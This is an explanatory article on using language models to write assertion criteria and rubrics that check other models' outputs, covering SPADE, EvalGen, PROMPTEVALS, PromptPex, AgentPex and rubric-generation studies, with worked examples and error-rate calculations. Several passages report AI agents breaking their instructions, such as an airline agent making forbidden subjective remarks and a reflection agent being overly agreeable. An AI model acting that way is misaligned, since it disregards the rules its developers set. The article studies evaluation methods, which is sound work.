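# Using language models to write the criteria that check other models' outputs

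## What assertion criteria are and why models are asked to write them

Many software products now use a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text in reply to text, to summarise documents, answer customers or pull facts out of records. Their developers cannot read every reply before it reaches a user, so they write checks on the replies. An assertion criterion is a plain-language statement of what a check tests for, such as that a summary has no more than three sentences. Writing a good list of criteria is slow and awkward, and since 2023 researchers have built tools that use LLMs to do part of it.

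The system being tested is usually an LLM pipeline, which has three parts: a prompt template, the input data that fill it, and the model that answers. The pipeline is run repeatedly on different inputs. The prompt template contains fixed instructions, with placeholders for the data that change between runs. *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of such templates with criteria for each, includes one that tells the model to act as a financial analyst and summarise a numerical table, which is inserted at the placeholder. The model must list the important highlights, at most five, in a professional and business-neutral tone, using only what the table contains.

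A developer can draw several criteria from that template. Each criterion is a statement that an output either meets or does not meet, such as "the response lists no more than five highlights". An assertion, or check, is a criterion in runnable form, written as code or as a question to a model, and it returns true or false for a given output. For the highlights criterion, a few lines of code that count the list items are enough.

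A criterion may check for something the prompt already requests, because models do not reliably follow instructions. *SPADE* (Shankar, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that writes film recommendations. Its developer finds notes that mention the viewer's race and adds an instruction against it, but the model may still break that instruction unpredictably on some inputs. Better models make such failures rarer, but a pipeline that goes wrong once in a thousand runs still produces a hundred bad outputs in a hundred thousand.

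Not every true-or-false statement about an output makes a useful criterion. Vir and colleagues sort five candidates for the financial template:

| Candidate criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most five highlights | Good | The prompt asks for it, and it is easy to measure |
| Professional, neutral tone | Good | The prompt sets it as a rule |
| No highlight repeated in other words | Good | Unstated, but it follows from the prompt |
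| Highlights are specific, not generic | Bad | Vague and hard to measure |
| Correct grammar and spelling | Bad | Nothing ties it to this task |

The grammar criterion is rejected because it would suit any text, so it checks nothing specific to what this developer wanted, even though nobody wants spelling mistakes in a financial summary and a spell-checker takes almost no compute. Tone and specificity are harder to tell apart, since both call for judgement and two readers could disagree about either. Tone is included because the developer wrote it down. Someone who had read a dozen bland summaries might well want to restore the specificity criterion in a more precise form, such as "each highlight cites at least one figure from the table". The five candidates also omit the template's last instruction, to use only the table, which should be included for the same reason as the first two.

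### Four demands on a criterion

To build their dataset, Vir and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write criteria in several passes. In the last pass, they told it to remove anything incorrect, redundant, irrelevant to the template or hard to validate.

"The response lists exactly five highlights" is incorrect because the template allows fewer, so a check built on it would flag a good summary of a small table. A criterion about grammar is irrelevant. "The list is limited to five items" is redundant beside "no more than five highlights" because it adds a check that only reports the same failure again. A criterion is validatable if checking it on an output gives a clear, repeatable answer. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, offers a usable test, which is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict.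 A criterion that relies on the word "specific" would probably fail this test.

Other researchers have arrived at similar demands. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a model write checklists for questions about images. Its prompt rules out redundant and unrelated items and tells the model to avoid subjective ones. Where a trustworthy answer exists, the model must also test the items' correctness directly by confirming that this answer passes every essential one. The prompt adds two demands to the four. Each item must cover a single point, so that a failure shows which point went wrong, and the items together must cover everything important in the question. The four demands don't ensure this coverage, because they apply only to items already on the list, and even an empty list would satisfy them.

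### What developers want to constrain

Vir and colleagues did not leave GPT-4o to guess what developers care about. They gave it a taxonomy from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *We Need Structured Output*, who asked 51 professionals at one large technology company for real cases in which they wanted to constrain a model's output. *PROMPTEVALS* describes these as interviews, but Liu and colleagues ran an online survey, in the autumn of 2023, among users of an internal tool for trying out prompts. Software engineers made up 58.8% of the respondents. The 134 cases fell into six categories:

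| Category | What it asks of the output | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output | A set format or template; valid JSON (a data format that programs read) | 26.1%; 16.4% |
| Multiple choice | One answer from a fixed list | 23.9% |
| Length | A number of characters, words or items | 16.4% |
| Semantic | Leave out certain content; include certain content; keep to a topic; follow a given grammar or dialect | 8.2%; 2.2%; 2.2%; 4.5% |
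| Style | A style, tone or persona | 6.7% |
| Preventing hallucination (invented content) | Stay truthful and grounded; do only what the prompt asks | 8.2%; 4.5% |

Some cases fall into more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Liu and colleagues call the first three categories low-level and the rest high-level. The financial template includes both kinds. The requirement for five highlights is a length constraint, the tone requirement is a style constraint, and the restriction to the table guards against hallucination.

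Most respondents wanted exact compliance, except on length and style, where approximate compliance was enough. The difference matters when writing a criterion, because "around five highlights" and "no more than five highlights" require different checks, and the second is plainly the one intended in the financial template. The shares come from a single company and measure what people wished to constrain, which may differ from what models most often get wrong.

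### Code, judges and two error rates

Code can count highlights but can't assess tone well, so developers send the output to an LLM judge with a question, such as whether the tone is professional and business-neutral, and take the answer as true or false. *RECAST* (2025), a paper on instructions with many constraints, makes the same distinction between rule-based constraints, which a Python function can verify, and model-based ones.

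According to Anthropic, code-based checks are fast, cheap, easy to debug and give the same answer every time, but they can reject valid outputs that take an unexpected form. Language models used as judges handle nuance and free-form text better, but they cost more, may answer differently on a second run, and need calibrating against people. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the EvalGen tool, adds that a judge's prompt is as sensitive to small changes in wording as any other prompt, so the judge has the same weaknesses as the model it checks.

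Both problems could arise in the financial pipeline. If the model numbers its highlights, a function that counts lines starting with a hyphen will find none and pass a list of nine. The table-only criterion is even harder to check with code. A function can confirm that every number in the summary appears in the table, but it will flag a growth rate that the model calculated correctly and miss a sentence that describes a decrease as an increase.

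Developers therefore need to know how well a whole set of checks performs, and the SPADE paper by Shankar and colleagues defines two measures for this. Take a set of checks F and some outputs that a person has labelled. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person considers output i good and 0 if bad. Let ŷᵢ be 1 if output i passes every check in F, and 0 if it fails even one. Then:

Coverage(F) = (number of outputs with yᵢ = 0 and ŷᵢ = 0) / (number with yᵢ = 0)

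False failure rate(F) = (number of outputs with yᵢ = 1 and ŷᵢ = 0) / (number with yᵢ = 1)

Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check flags, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of good outputs that at least one check flags.

Suppose a developer labels ten financial summaries, and considers numbers 1 to 6 good and 7 to 10 bad. Summary 7 has seven highlights. Summary 8 has eight, in a chatty tone. Summary 9 quotes an invented figure, and summary 10 calls a fall in revenue a rise. The developer runs three checks:

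- The count, in code, flags 7 and 8.
- The tone judge flags 8 and, wrongly, 5.
- The number check, in code, flags 9 and, wrongly, 3, which contains a correctly calculated growth rate.

The set catches three of the four bad summaries, so its coverage is 75%. It also wrongly flags two of the six good ones, an FFR of 33%, even though no single check wrongly flags more than one. These errors add up because an output that fails any one check fails the whole set. Adding a check can raise coverage but can never lower the FFR, so a long list of plausible criteria may do harm.

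If the developer drops the tone judge, coverage stays at 75%, since the count already catches summary 8, and the FFR falls to 17%. The judge looks unnecessary on this sample, but without it an eleventh summary with four chatty highlights would get through. Both rates depend on which outputs the developer labeled, and a small sample can easily lack a whole type of failure. The coverage figure alone also doesn't show why a bad output escaped. Summary 10 escaped even though there was a criterion against misreporting the table, because the number check implemented that criterion too narrowly.

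### Why developers find criteria hard to write

Vir and colleagues consider deciding what to check harder than programming the checks. The right criteria depend on the data, the use and the end users, and they have to reflect both the developer's preferences and the distinctive ways language models fail. Shankar and colleagues add more practical difficulties in the SPADE paper. Nobody can foresee every failure, each check takes time to write, and many people who build pipelines have little programming experience. Too many uninformative checks also overwhelm whoever monitors the results.

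Interviews from 2025 show much the same trouble. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, spoke to 19 people who build products on language models, and 13 of them struggled to decide what to measure or what counted as good. One said she did not know what good looked like before release. A list of banned words is hard to apply to a music catalogue, where the lyrics contain every word on the list and band names sometimes contain one too. Another team chose "groundedness", meaning that answers rest on the customer's own documents, because colleagues objected to it least. A sample of 19 people recruited through professional networks and industry events cannot establish how common the problem is across the industry, but their accounts show that it outlasted the first wave of tools.

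Developers ask models to write criteria because the template already states much of what they want, and a model can turn those instructions into a list in seconds. People take much longer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, for 5,000 dialogues. Few product teams could match that effort, especially when the template changes every week. In a study of the EvalGen tool with nine practitioners, eight were pleasantly surprised that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and one said the suggestions helped with "writer's block". The sessions were short and mostly used a task that the researchers supplied, so they are better evidence that the suggestions are a welcome starting point than that they are complete.

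A serious objection is that a model that reads only the template can draw only on what the template contains or implies. In the same trial, one participant graded some outputs before choosing criteria and found rules that the prompt did not include. Shankar and colleagues call the wider pattern criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes their criteria. If they are right, neither a person nor a model can write a complete list before seeing outputs.

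### Assertion lists and rubrics

The SPADE team put a prototype online in November 2023, and people ran it on their own prompts more than 2,000 times. The full system reads successive versions of a prompt for signs of earlier failures, then uses labelled outputs to help select a small set of checks. EvalGen followed in spring 2024 and let people edit the criteria while grading outputs. *PROMPTEVALS* (2025) supplied 2,087 templates and 12,623 criteria, enough to train small models to write criteria. Much of the work since then is called rubric generation. *RubricBench* (2026) compares rubrics written by models with human standards, and *From Cases to Criteria* (November 2026) drafts a rubric for a new question from stored rubrics for earlier ones.

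A rubric is a set of criteria for one task, sometimes with weights. Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics that score several dimensions of quality from "atomic" ones, in which every item is a yes-or-no question. A checklist is an atomic rubric, and so is the list of assertions for the financial template. Engineers use these terms loosely. In one of Anthropic's sample configurations, for a customer-support agent, the LLM judge's rubric contains a list labelled "assertions". A judge's prompt in *RubricBench* uses a checklist whose sample item, whether a response has exactly five points, is nearly the same as the criterion from the financial template.

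Assertions differ from rubrics in how they are used. A developer runs assertions on every output of one template and can discard or retry the outputs that fail. Researchers often write a rubric for a single question, to compare answers or to compute a reward, the number that a model learns to increase during reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains that separate checklist items give denser feedback for this training than one score for the whole response.

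The effect of a bad item depends on how it is used. Summary 3 in the example above wrongly failed the number check but passed the other two. If the checks are a set of assertions, that one failure means the whole summary fails. The summary would still score two out of three in a rubric that adds up the same items. In training, however, the mistaken item would be applied repeatedly, and each time the model would get slightly more reward for leaving out the growth rate.

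## Getting a model to write a first list of criteria

The simplest way to get a first list is to give a model the prompt template and ask it for criteria. Developers can also show the model earlier versions of the template, or criteria people have written for similar tasks. Chen and colleagues sort automated methods similarly, by the source of their information: the task description, sample outputs, or outside material such as stored rubrics, each of which leaves out different things.

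### The prompt template alone

Vir and colleagues had GPT-4o write the first lists for *PROMPTEVALS*, giving it no information about the task except the template. They put the template at the start of the request and explained that the developer wants assertions to run on every output. They then turned each constraint category from the survey of 51 professionals into a question, such as whether the output has to pick from a predefined list of options or whether it should avoid certain terms. Finally, they asked for a list of constraints, each with a short description and one of ten type names.

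For the financial template, a good reply would pair "no more than five highlights" with the type `length_constraints`, the tone rule with `stylistic_constraints`, and the rule to use only the table with `stay_truthful`.

The categories prompt the model to look for kinds of requirement it might otherwise miss, and they tie each criterion to something developers have actually asked for. A vague item such as "the response is coherent" fits none of the ten types, but the model could still put a general demand for good grammar under `follow_grammar`, which is meant for things like a programming language or a dialect. Asking about every category may also lead the model to find something for each. Vir and colleagues did not compare lists written with and without the categories, so their work doesn't show how much the categories help. The lists still had missing and unnecessary items, so two more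 passes follow the first.

### The history of edits

Developers usually revise a prompt template after first writing it, adding an instruction when an output disappoints them, so the edits form a rough record of what went wrong. Shankar and colleagues built SPADE on this observation. They call the difference between two successive versions a prompt delta. Let P₀ be the empty string and Pᵢ be version i of the template. ΔPᵢ is the set of sentences the developer added or removed between Pᵢ₋₁ and Pᵢ. A reworded sentence counts as one removal and one addition.

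Their worked example is the film recommendation pipeline, in seven versions:

| Version | Edit | Category | Criterion it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds the task: a personalised note on why this user should watch this film | Inclusion | Personalised and relevant to the user |
| 2 | Adds: include elements of genre, cast and themes that match the user's interests | Inclusion | Refers to those interests |
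| 3 | Adds: keep the note concise | Qualitative | Concise |
| 4 | Rewords version 3's sentence to set a limit of 100 words | Count | No more than 100 words |
| 5 | Replaces version 2's sentence: mention the genre and any cast shared with films the user has watched | Inclusion | Mentions the genre; shared cast is accurate |
| 6 | Adds: mention any awards or critical acclaim | Inclusion | Refers to awards or acclaim |
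| 7 | Adds: leave out race, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes | Exclusion | No sensitive attributes |

A model that read only version 7 could find five of these criteria. The version history adds the two from versions 2 and 3, but neither helps much. The one from version 3, "concise", is redundant once there is a word limit. The one from version 2 keeps the reference to themes, which the developer dropped in version 5. The developer may still want it, but replacing a loose sentence with a more exact one looks like a change of mind, and the edit alone isn't enough to tell.

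The sixth criterion is also slightly wrong. The template requires awards or acclaim only if the film has received any, but the criterion always requires a mention of them. A check built on it would therefore flag a truthful note about a film that has neither.

To see how developers edit prompts, Shankar and colleagues studied 19 pipelines from users of LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM pipelines. The pipelines ranged from one that wrote workout summaries to a statistics tutor, and each had between three and 11 versions. Two of the researchers sorted the edits into categories, which they revised four times. About 35% of the categories they identified across the edits covered structural changes, either to the layout of the prompt or to the format of the output, and the other 65% covered changes to content.

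The finished taxonomy has nine categories. Five lead fairly directly to a criterion: instructions about format, quantity, what to include, what to exclude, and qualities such as a friendly tone. In the other four, which are less direct, a developer adds an example of a good response, clarifies a word (changing "discuss" to "explain"), adds a placeholder for new data, or describes a step of the work, such as analysing the user's viewing history first. The output may not show whether the model followed that last instruction.

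SPADE has a model assign these categories, so Shankar and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could do it. In October 2023, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.81 against their own labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model assigns). That score is good enough to be useful, but the test used the same 19 pipelines that had produced the categories. Also, a correct label doesn't guarantee a sensible criterion, as the edit about awards shows.

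Shankar and colleagues decided against asking a model to write assertions for the whole prompt because it missed parts of the prompt. In January 2024, they also tried having GPT-4 go straight from the edits to finished assertions, and it left out several that clearly matched their categories. SPADE therefore asks for criteria in plain language first and then for code. The researchers don't report the number of omissions in either case, and they remark that a single step might already be enough because models were improving so quickly. That was almost three years ago, so the argument from omissions needs new evidence.

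Two of their other reasons for using the prompt's history depend less on the model being weak. Developers sometimes delete instructions to make a prompt cheaper to run while still expecting the same behaviour, and only the history shows what they deleted. Successive wordings can also suggest several ways to check an ambiguous instruction.

This approach needs a history of prompt versions, however. Most of the 2,000 or so runs of the online prototype involved a single version of a prompt, and the average run produced 3.3 assertions. A long history leads to too many assertions that check the same thing. One pipeline for summarising lectures had 14 prompt versions, with many edits to the same paragraph, and ten of the resulting assertions tested for the lecture's central thesis.

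### Criteria written for similar tasks

Criteria that people have written for similar tasks may cover things that neither the template nor its history contains. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) tested whether a model can borrow from such criteria, using HealthBench's medical questions and physician-written rubrics. For each new question, a search model finds the 20 most similar questions in a stored set and adds them, with their rubrics, to the request. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, then writes the new rubric.

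Dhole compared this with one request with no examples and another with randomly chosen ones. A second model matched each generated criterion with the closest one written by a physician, and each physician's criterion with the closest generated one, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. The first two rows below come from 300 HealthBench questions.

| Measure | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples |
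|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the physicians' rubrics | 0.521 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| Rank correlation with scores from the physicians' rubrics | 0.426 | 0.466 | 0.545 |
| Reference criteria with no close match in the generated list | 56.4% | – | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria with no close match in the reference list | 55.7% | – | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | – | 17.0% |

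Random examples account for more than half of the gain in similarity, which suggests that much of that gain comes from showing the model what a rubric looks like. They account for only a third of the gain in correlation. Correlation compares the scores the same answers get under two rubrics, so it is closer to what a user of the rubric needs. On ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions, random examples did not raise similarity at all, while similar examples raised it from 0.514 to 0.576.

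One HealthBench question came from someone in labour at a small rural health post, who asked what to do about complications. The physicians' 14 criteria include advice to raise the hips if the umbilical cord slips out first. They also penalise advice to attempt manoeuvres that a person in labour can't perform alone. The model wrote two lists for this question, and neither mentions the umbilical cord. Without examples, it wrote ten general items, such as recommending transfer to a hospital with a surgical unit. With similar examples, it wrote 12 items that suited the setting better and covered preparations for transport, but several of them rewarded or penalised the same advice about transfer.

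The list written without examples also attaches negative points to good behaviour in five of its ten items, a fault that a similarity score could easily miss. A judge adds up the points of every item that an answer meets, so one of these items takes five points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". The positive items total 17 points and these five total −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero if the judge applied the list literally. The list written with similar examples has the same error in one item. Errors like this may help explain why the physicians' own answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics and 0.408 under rubrics written with similar examples.

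The method needs good existing criteria to borrow from. A company with dozens of reviewed templates may have them, but the first team to build a new kind of product will not. Dhole also tested single questions, which differ somewhat from a template that has to work for thousands of inputs.

### Rules extracted in order to test a prompt

Software testers often start from a specification, which sets out what a program accepts and what it must return. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that has a model extract such a specification from a prompt. The model first describes valid inputs, then lists rules for the output. The tool uses both to generate test inputs, some aimed at each rule and some at its opposite, to provoke failures.

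The running example is a prompt that takes a sentence and one word from it and returns the word's part of speech as a short tag. One extracted rule is that the output must contain only the tag. The model also adds a rule that the input must be a single word, although the prompt doesn't specify how to handle a two-word term such as "ice cream". A developer who reads the extracted specification can notice such gaps in the prompt and fill them.

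The instructions for extraction require each rule to be concrete and independent of the others. The model has to generalise from any example in the prompt and leave out anything about how the output depends on the input. This makes the rules easy to apply, but they can only check that a reply is a tag and nothing more, not that it is the right tag. Applied to the financial template, the same policy would keep the limit of five highlights but lose the restriction to the table, which is probably the criterion whose failure would do the most harm. Sharma and colleagues accept this limitation and describe their tests as tests of compliance, not correctness.

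An LLM judge found that, on average across 22 prompts, 89% of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt. Many of the rest came from a prompt for sorting news articles into categories. That prompt doesn't specify whether the reply may include an explanation, but the model added a rule against one. Asking the developer about that rule would be useful, but using it as a check without review could reject good outputs.

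The evidence that the rules are complete is weaker than it looks. Sharma and colleagues built a second prompt from a description of the task plus the extracted rules, ran both prompts on the same tests, and compared how often the outputs broke the original instructions. The agreement was 96.8%, but they measured it by cosine similarity, which ignores how high the failure rates are overall. If one prompt failed on 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of tests across four models, and the other failed twice as often on each, the agreement would still be 100%. Two prompts can also fail equally often for different reasons. A better sign that the rules are useful is that tests built from them provoked more failures than tests a model wrote without them, on all four models tried.

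*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) adapts the idea to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps and call other software. Its tool, AgentPex, extracts rules about both the agent's text and the order of its steps. It extracted 68 output rules and 36 sequence rules from the instructions for one airline's customer-service agent. When a customer asked that agent to cancel duplicate bookings, it cancelled the right two and got full marks on a benchmark that scores only the outcome. AgentPex marked the agent down for several breaches. For example, the agent told the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", but the instructions forbid subjective comments.

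To prevent invented rules, AgentPex tells the model to extract only rules that the instructions state directly, and to return nothing if there are none. This is stricter than the approach of Vir and colleagues, who accepted the unstated criterion against repeated highlights. AgentPex is less strict when it has the model predict a plan for each task. It faulted the airline agent for not checking that the cancellations had gone through, a step that came from the predicted plan. The check is sensible, but a developer should know which complaints are based on written instructions and which on a model's prediction of good practice.

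### Typical faults of a first list

Generic criteria are the easiest fault to spot. One *PROMPTEVALS* template asks a model to help draft an academic paper one sentence at a time, with three numbered options for each sentence. For this template, Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model with no special training for the task, listed criteria such as coherence, relevance, completeness, politeness, accuracy, clarity, grammar and spelling. None of its first 12 criteria mentioned the three options.

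Small models also write too much. Vir and colleagues counted the criteria per template on their test set:

| Source of the list | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no special training | 28.2 |
| Mistral 7B, no special training | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o, single pass | 7.6 |
| Reference criteria | 6.0 |

Some of the surplus is repetition. One Mistral list checks whether the response starts with an emoji and, separately, whether each summarised sentence starts with a unique one. The request may also have contributed to the surplus. Vir and colleagues trained their own models with a request for as many specific and reasonable concepts as the model could think of. If the untrained models received the same wording, as the heading of one Mistral list suggests, they were partly following instructions.

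A less obvious fault is a criterion that can't be checked from a single output. After training on *PROMPTEVALS*, Mistral wrote a much better list for the academic template, but one criterion required the model to keep generating sentences until the draft is finished or the user types "quit". Each reply contains the options for only one sentence, so checking whether the model stopped too early requires the whole conversation. A limit on response time would raise a similar problem, because the text of a reply doesn't include how long it took to produce.

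Telling the model to stick to concrete, checkable rules reduces these faults but may skew the list towards rules that models already follow. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of an agent, built on GPT-4o, that helped people reflect. The agent mostly followed the countable rules in its instructions. In one of the two studies, 72% of its replies kept to a limit of two sentences, and scripted endings appeared in 98% of sessions. It didn't follow the rules about manner, such as not being overly agreeable. This evidence covers one model under two prompts, and other models may behave differently. But if the pattern is common, a list of easy checks will pass many outputs that the developer would dislike.

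### Whether every task needs its own list

In *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), a model writes new criteria for each question before it scores the answers. A developer might prefer one good list for everything, since writing a new list for every task takes effort, but Gupta and colleagues argue against fixed lists and support their argument with a theorem.

Take any finite set of criteria c₁, …, cₙ, each of which assigns a number to every pair of a question x and an answer y. Let R(x, y) be the true quality of the answer, and try to predict R with a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant β. The theorem is that, whatever the criteria, there is some R that varies and yet satisfies

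min E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

where the minimum is over all weights α₁, …, αₙ and all values of β. The right-hand side is the error from guessing the average quality every time, so for this R the criteria are worthless.

The proof treats each criterion, minus its average, as a vector, with E[XY] as the dot product of X and Y. The n criteria span at most n dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space of all possible quality scores has more than n dimensions, so it contains a direction at right angles to every criterion. If R varies along that direction, it has no correlation with any weighted sum of the criteria.

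Suppose financial summaries either respect the limit of five highlights or don't, and either have the right figures or don't, with all four combinations equally common. If quality means having the right figures, the highlight criterion alone doesn't predict it, but adding a criterion for the figures fixes this. The theorem guarantees that there is still another goal that is uncorrelated with both criteria and with every weighted sum of them. In this example, that goal counts a summary as good if it passes both criteria or fails both. No developer has this goal, and even if one did, a line of code that compared the two results would capture it exactly, because the theorem covers only weighted sums.

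So every list fails to capture some goal, but it may be a goal that nobody holds. The theorem also applies to lists written for each question, as long as the number of criteria per question has a limit. Let c₁(x, y) be the score of answer y on the first criterion that CARMO writes for question x, let c₂(x, y) be its score on the second, and so on. These functions form a finite set, so they too fail to capture some goal. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture, informally, that adaptive criteria escape the problem. They describe their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as a refutation of how such criteria perform in practice.

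Experiments give better support for specific criteria. Dhole had several models choose between a good and a bad answer to HealthBench questions, using physician-made criteria of different breadth: five that applied to every question, 37 shared among groups of questions, or a separate set for each question. The separate sets gave the most accurate choices. The models often found that both answers met the broad criteria, which produced ties. The test favored specific criteria, though, because Dhole made the bad answers by having a model follow rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Those answers were likely to have the faults that a question's own rubric would catch.

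A list for a prompt template falls between these cases, since it is specific to the task but has to stay the same for every input. The film criterion about awards fails because it suits the template but not every film.

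## Adding missed criteria and removing bad ones

A first list of criteria usually omits some requirements and includes items that don't belong, so researchers have a model revise it. For *PROMPTEVALS*, Vir and colleagues had GPT-4o add criteria in one pass and remove them in a second. GPT-4o worked from the prompt template alone in both passes, whereas the main workflows published in 2026 also show sample answers to the model.

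### Two more passes over the same template

In each pass, GPT-4o received the original request with a different ending. The prompt included the template, the questions about constraint categories and the list from the previous pass. In the adding pass, Vir and colleagues told GPT-4o to add constraints "stated in the prompt template and not already covered" and return the combined list. In the removing pass, they told it to delete anything that failed one of the four requirements for a criterion. GPT-4o returned only the new list, without reasons for its deletions.

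The table below illustrates how the list for the financial template might change. It is an invented example, not an entry from the dataset.

| Criterion | First list | After adding | After removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than five highlights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Professional, neutral tone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No highlight repeated in other words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highlights are specific, not generic | Yes | Yes | Removed: hard to validate |
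| Correct grammar and spelling | Yes | Yes | Removed: irrelevant |
| Uses only information in the table | – | Added | Yes |
| Covers the important points in the table | – | Added | Removed: hard to validate |

The rule against repetition has to come from the first pass, because the template doesn't state it and the adding pass is meant to add only stated requirements.

The last row shows how the removing pass can undo the adding pass. The template requires important highlights, so the adding pass should add a criterion for them. But two experts could easily disagree about what is important, so the removing pass could justifiably delete that criterion. The developer ends up with four sound criteria, none of which checks the template's main requirement, and no notice that anything is missing. A more precise wording, such as "mentions the largest change in the table", would solve the problem,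 but neither pass prompts GPT-4o to reword criteria.

Putting the removing pass last means that GPT-4o also reviews its own additions. Nothing restores a good criterion that it deletes by mistake.

### What the audits measured

Two authors reviewed 200 criteria from the first lists by hand, and both reviewed the same 50. On those 50, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. For a sample of 20 prompts, the first lists needed 27 additions and 22 removals, an average of 1.35 additions and 1.1 removals per prompt.

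Vir and colleagues then checked the final lists for 200 templates. On average, each list needed fewer than 0.02 additions and fewer than 0.2 removals, so there were fewer than four additions and fewer than 40 removals in total.

Twenty prompts is a small sample, but chance alone can't plausibly explain a drop of that size. At the old rate, 200 lists would have needed about 270 additions. It is less clear what the reviewers were measuring. They wrote the paper but not the prompts, so they couldn't know what the developers wanted but had left unsaid. They had also chosen the rules that GPT-4o used to remove criteria, so a list filtered by those rules was likely to look right to them. The kappa shows that two authors applied the same standard to the first lists, but they report no kappa for the final lists.

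The reviewers also edited an existing list, which makes a wrong item easier to notice than an absent one. The lengths of the lists give some reason to worry that reviewers overlooked missing criteria. Reviewers of the first lists added slightly more than they removed, so their corrected lists would have been about 0.25 criteria longer. But GPT-4o's single-pass lists on the test set averaged 7.6 criteria, and the final lists averaged 6.0. If the two sets of figures are comparable, GPT-4o shortened lists that people would have lengthened, yet the reviewers of the final lists found almost nothing missing. Different samples or a different request might explain this. A better audit would have had the reviewers write their own lists from the template before they saw GPT-4o's.

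No one audited the lists between the two extra passes, so the figures don't show how much each pass contributed. Vir and colleagues also argue for several passes because single-pass lists score low on the benchmark, but the benchmark's reference lists come from those same passes.

### When a list makes a judge worse

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that writing criteria from the prompt alone can be a weakness. The paper tests whether generated criteria help a judge pick the better of two answers.

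They used two sets of answer pairs. JudgeBench has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and they took the 350 pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both answers. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has about 10,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. Each judge chose an answer directly when it had no criteria. When it had criteria, which it wrote itself, it scored each answer on each criterion separately, and the answer with the higher total won.

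| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written from the prompt and eight sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

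Criteria written from the prompt alone cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell for both judges on both tests. Shen and colleagues call these rubrics naively generated, although the request that produced them was careful and asked for specific criteria that don't overlap, each worth one point with a clear pass or fail.

An accuracy below 50% suggests that the criteria favoured bad answers, but ties could also cause it. An answer wins only if its total is strictly higher, and the paper doesn't explain how a tie counts. If 30% of the pairs tied and counted as errors, the judge could be right on 61% of the remaining pairs and still score 42.9%. Broad criteria that both answers meet produce ties, as Dhole found with HealthBench questions.

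The judge also saw only the answer and one criterion, without the question, and was told not to use outside knowledge. The prompt requesting the criteria forbade any that answered the question directly. When a question has one right answer, these restrictions leave few ways to notice that an answer is wrong. It is easier to write criteria from a template that states its requirements explicitly, like the financial one, so a developer using such a template shouldn't expect a loss this large. Still, the result shows that a list of criteria can look reasonable and work worse than having no list.

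Sample answers helped most on JudgeBench with GPT-4o, where they added 24 points before any refinement. But in the other three columns, criteria written with samples still did slightly worse than using no criteria.

The source of the samples mattered too. Four came from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model at the time. The full method with adjusted weights reached 72.4% on JudgeBench with samples from Gemini alone, but 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone. Shen and colleagues credit the diversity of the samples. Gemini may instead have helped because it solved more of the questions, so its answers showed what a correct solution contains. A developer who samples only from the model inside the product would probably see the smaller benefit.

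### Finding what is missing

*Rethinking Rubric Generation* is one of three workflows from 2026 that add criteria after looking at answers. The other two appear in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of about 110,000 questions with generated rubrics, and *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), which measures how good the lists of criteria are after each step.

| | First list | Adding | Removing |
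|---|---|---|---|
| Vir and colleagues | From the template | Requirements stated in the template but missing from the list | Incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or hard to validate |
| Li and colleagues | Drafts from several models, each based on a sample answer | Merges the drafts, then adds harder criteria drawn from two strong answers | Duplicates and conflicts, during the merge only |
| Shen and colleagues | One draft, based on eight sample answers | Splits any criterion that more than two samples meet | Overlaps, conflicts and criteria that favour a weaker model |
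| Tkachenko and colleagues | Best of five drafts, based on sample answers | Fills gaps from the other drafts, the prompt and test answers | Criteria that favour a weaker model or that an evasive answer could meet |

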